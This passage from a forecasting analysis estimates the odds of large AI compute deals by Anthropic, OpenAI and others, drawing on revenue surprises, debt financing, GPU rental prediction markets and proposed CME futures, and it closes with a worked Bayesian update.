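Revenue that beats the laboratory's own plan is a better signal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company could lose customers to competitors if it buys too little capacity and be unable to pay if it buys too much. EconoTimes reports that he described planning around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which means Anthropic expects to do better about nine times out of ten.

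In an invented example of that policy, a laboratory estimates that it could afford $40 billion of computing in a low-growth year and $100 billion in a median year, and it reserves the lower amount. It will be able to afford more than it reserved nine times out of ten, and at least $60 billion more half the time. When that happens, it has to buy extra capacity at short notice or turn customers away, so cautious planning normally leads to regular additional purchases.

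Anthropic's purchases in 2026 fit this pattern. It was the buyer in nine of the last 14 large deals, and it spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was also behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, using computing power equal to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. But Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed most of its current commitments, and the company may now be planning on less cautious assumptions.

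The record is too short to measure how revenue affects dealmaking. As a rule of thumb, I would multiply or divide a buyer's deal rate by no more than 1.5 after a large revenue surprise.

For Anthropic, very good news raises the forecast chance of a deal of $10 billion or more within three months from 89% to 97%, and very bad news lowers it to 78%.

### Does a large purchase reduce the next one?

A laboratory with years of capacity on order has less to gain from another contract. Its existing commitments also worry lenders, and it may prefer to wait for the next generation of chips. Evidence from the three largest buyers is mixed on whether large existing orders make new deals less likely.

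OpenAI signed six large deals between September 2025 and February 2026, then announced no priced deal of that size for nine months. At its earlier pace of about one a month, a gap that long would be extremely unlikely, so its announcements did slow down. But OpenAI still wanted more capacity and found other ways to get it. It leased the Ohio campus in August, probably for more than $100 billion, and plans to develop the Georgia site itself.

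In April 2026, Anthropic made agreements with Broadcom and Amazon worth at least $261 billion together. Seven more of its deals have since become public, all under $50 billion, so large purchases may reduce the size of later deals more than their number. Another possible explanation is timing, because SpaceX could supply computers almost at once, while the April agreements will take years to deliver.

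Meta's talks about renting computers to Anthropic may be a sign that it has spare capacity, since a company short of computers has little reason to rent them out. SiliconANGLE suggests Meta could use the rent to recover some of its spending. That same week, though, Meta committed more than $50 billion to a data centre campus in Louisiana.

The safest adjustment is to use each buyer's own rate over the last twelve months. OpenAI's rate of 0.17 deals a month already reflects its slowdown, so discounting it further would count the same evidence twice.

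### Can the companies still borrow?

In August 2026, Epoch AI argued that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its test case was the nearly $50 billion of debt funding Anthropic's leased chips and data centres.

The strongest part of the argument is that lenders arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue shot up, so they were betting on growth they had not yet seen. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip financing as the first transaction on a platform for more than 20 GW of computing through 2028 for labs including OpenAI. Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if Anthropic pays on time.

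The strongest objection is that most of the lenders relied on Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic. Only $4.5 billion of the debt, or 9%, came without any support from a supplier. Epoch AI acknowledges that the lending depended on this support, but suppliers would find it much harder to provide at the planned scale. The chip financing provided $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW. On the same terms, 20 GW would need up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion of it. Each guarantee shrinks as the laboratory pays its rent, but the first five-year leases would still be running in 2028. If AI revenue fell, many of the guarantees could come due at once.

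Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore convincing for a forecast covering the next few months and much less so for one about 2028.

Falling share prices are a poor reason to lower a short-term forecast. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) describes a record 33% fall in July 2026 in South Korea's main share index, which two makers of AI memory chips dominate. But in August, Anthropic's contracts with Volta, Nscale and Lambda became public, as did OpenAI's Ohio lease. The companies had probably been negotiating for months, so a longer slump could still reduce dealmaking. Armani also cites European Central Bank staff who think a correction in AI share prices is likely but that nobody can know when it will come, which is little help in forecasting deals by a set date.

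Credit trouble among the neoclouds deserves more weight. Nebius, Volta, Nscale and Lambda, all neoclouds, were the suppliers in four of the last 14 large deals. If lenders stopped financing neoclouds and the neoclouds' customers didn't sign with other suppliers, there would be four fewer large deals a year, and the chance of a $10 billion deal within three months would fall from 97% to 92%. The forecast for $100 billion deals would stay the same, because no neocloud has signed one.

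### The price of renting a chip

Kalshi and Polymarket, two websites where people bet on future events, list contracts on the hourly rent of Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs). For example, one Kalshi contract paid $1 if the rent of an H200 chip averaged more than $5 an hour in August. It cost 30 cents on August 6, which implies a chance of about 30% (Roberts 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). On Polymarket, people bet on which range the rent will fall in at the end of the year. Both sites settle their contracts using an index from the data company Ornn (Denk and Shehdula, *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*).

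These prices rose for much of 2026. On Kalshi, the implied rent of an H100 went from about $1.70 an hour in March to $2.75 in August. The newer B200 cost $6.17 an hour on August 17, and Polymarket traders gave a 5% chance that its price would end the year below $3.50.

Those estimates were based on very little trading. By July 27, traders had exchanged $4.4 million of GPU contracts on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket. The total is about one ten-thousandth of the value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale. Two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price was typically still about 10% away from the final result. Armani found even less trading on whether AI spending will pay off, with $124,000 exchanged in contracts on Nvidia's data centre revenue, Nvidia's profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue.

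Futures could draw in larger traders. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced futures on the rental price of H100 and B200 chips, based on indexes from Silicon Data. Each contract covers 730 hours, or about a month of rent for one chip, and settles in cash, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). At $2.75 an hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000. Traders could take positions up to three years ahead.

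The futures have not launched. CME had planned to start trading on October 5, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval by then from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The CFTC asked for public comments and received more than 100 (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On November 4, CME agreed to a further 60-day review, so trading can't begin before early 2027. 金融界, relaying reports by the Financial Times and The Information, reports that the regulator is worried about the indexes, because companies negotiate most rents in private and a few large suppliers might be able to manipulate the published price.

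Even a busy futures market would be only indirect evidence about the next long contract. Silicon Data's indexes follow on-demand rents, while a five-year price depends more on the cost of the chips and the buyer's credit. An unused hour of computing can't be stored, so traders can't connect today's price to a later one by buying now and holding it, as they can with oil. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, cites a working paper which found that compute futures would therefore reflect expected rents plus a premium for risk.

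The contracts also cover only certain Nvidia chips, while Anthropic's $161 billion of Broadcom leases are for other hardware. New chip generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a six-year compute deal will outlast several of them. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) warns that the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete by the time the contract ends.

It is unclear which way a change in rents should move the forecast. A laboratory facing high rents might reserve capacity before they rise further, or it might wait. Rents rose by more than half between March and August, but the number of large deals per quarter barely changed. A long, steep fall in rents would be more informative, because it would suggest that new capacity was arriving faster than customers could use it. Smaller changes in rents are not a good reason to change a forecast of deals.

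### A worked update

Suppose a major newspaper reports that Anthropic and Microsoft are in advanced talks about a new contract worth well over $10 billion, and we want to forecast whether they will announce it within three months. Before the report, the base rate for this pair was 18%.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

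new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if a deal is coming ÷ chance of the report if none is).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured either probability in it for compute deals, but the 40% success rate for reported talks implies a rough ratio.

1. The market rate implies 3.5 deals in three months. Spread over 48 pairs of buyers and suppliers, that gives an average pair a chance of about 7%, or odds of 0.075.
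2. After a report of talks, the estimated chance is 40%, or odds of 0.67.
3. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.67 ÷ 0.075, or about 9.
4. For Anthropic and Microsoft, the old odds are 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22.
5. The new odds are 0.22 × 9 = 1.98, which is a probability of 1.98 ÷ 2.98, or about 66%.

| Assumed success rate of reported talks | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
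| 10% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 40% | 9 | 66% |
| 75% | 40 | 90% |

The range is wide because the success rate comes from three cases. Advanced talks probably succeed more often than the early ones between Anthropic and Meta, which is a reason to go somewhat above 66%, but the shortage of reports about failed talks is a reason to go below it. A second newspaper report quoting the same sources adds almost no independent evidence, so it shouldn't multiply the odds by nine again.

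The forecast should also fall as time passes without an announcement. Suppose it starts at 66%, and a successful deal is equally likely to become public at any time in the three months. After two months without an announcement, the chance of one in the last month is (0.66 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.66 ÷ 3 + 0.34), or about 39%.
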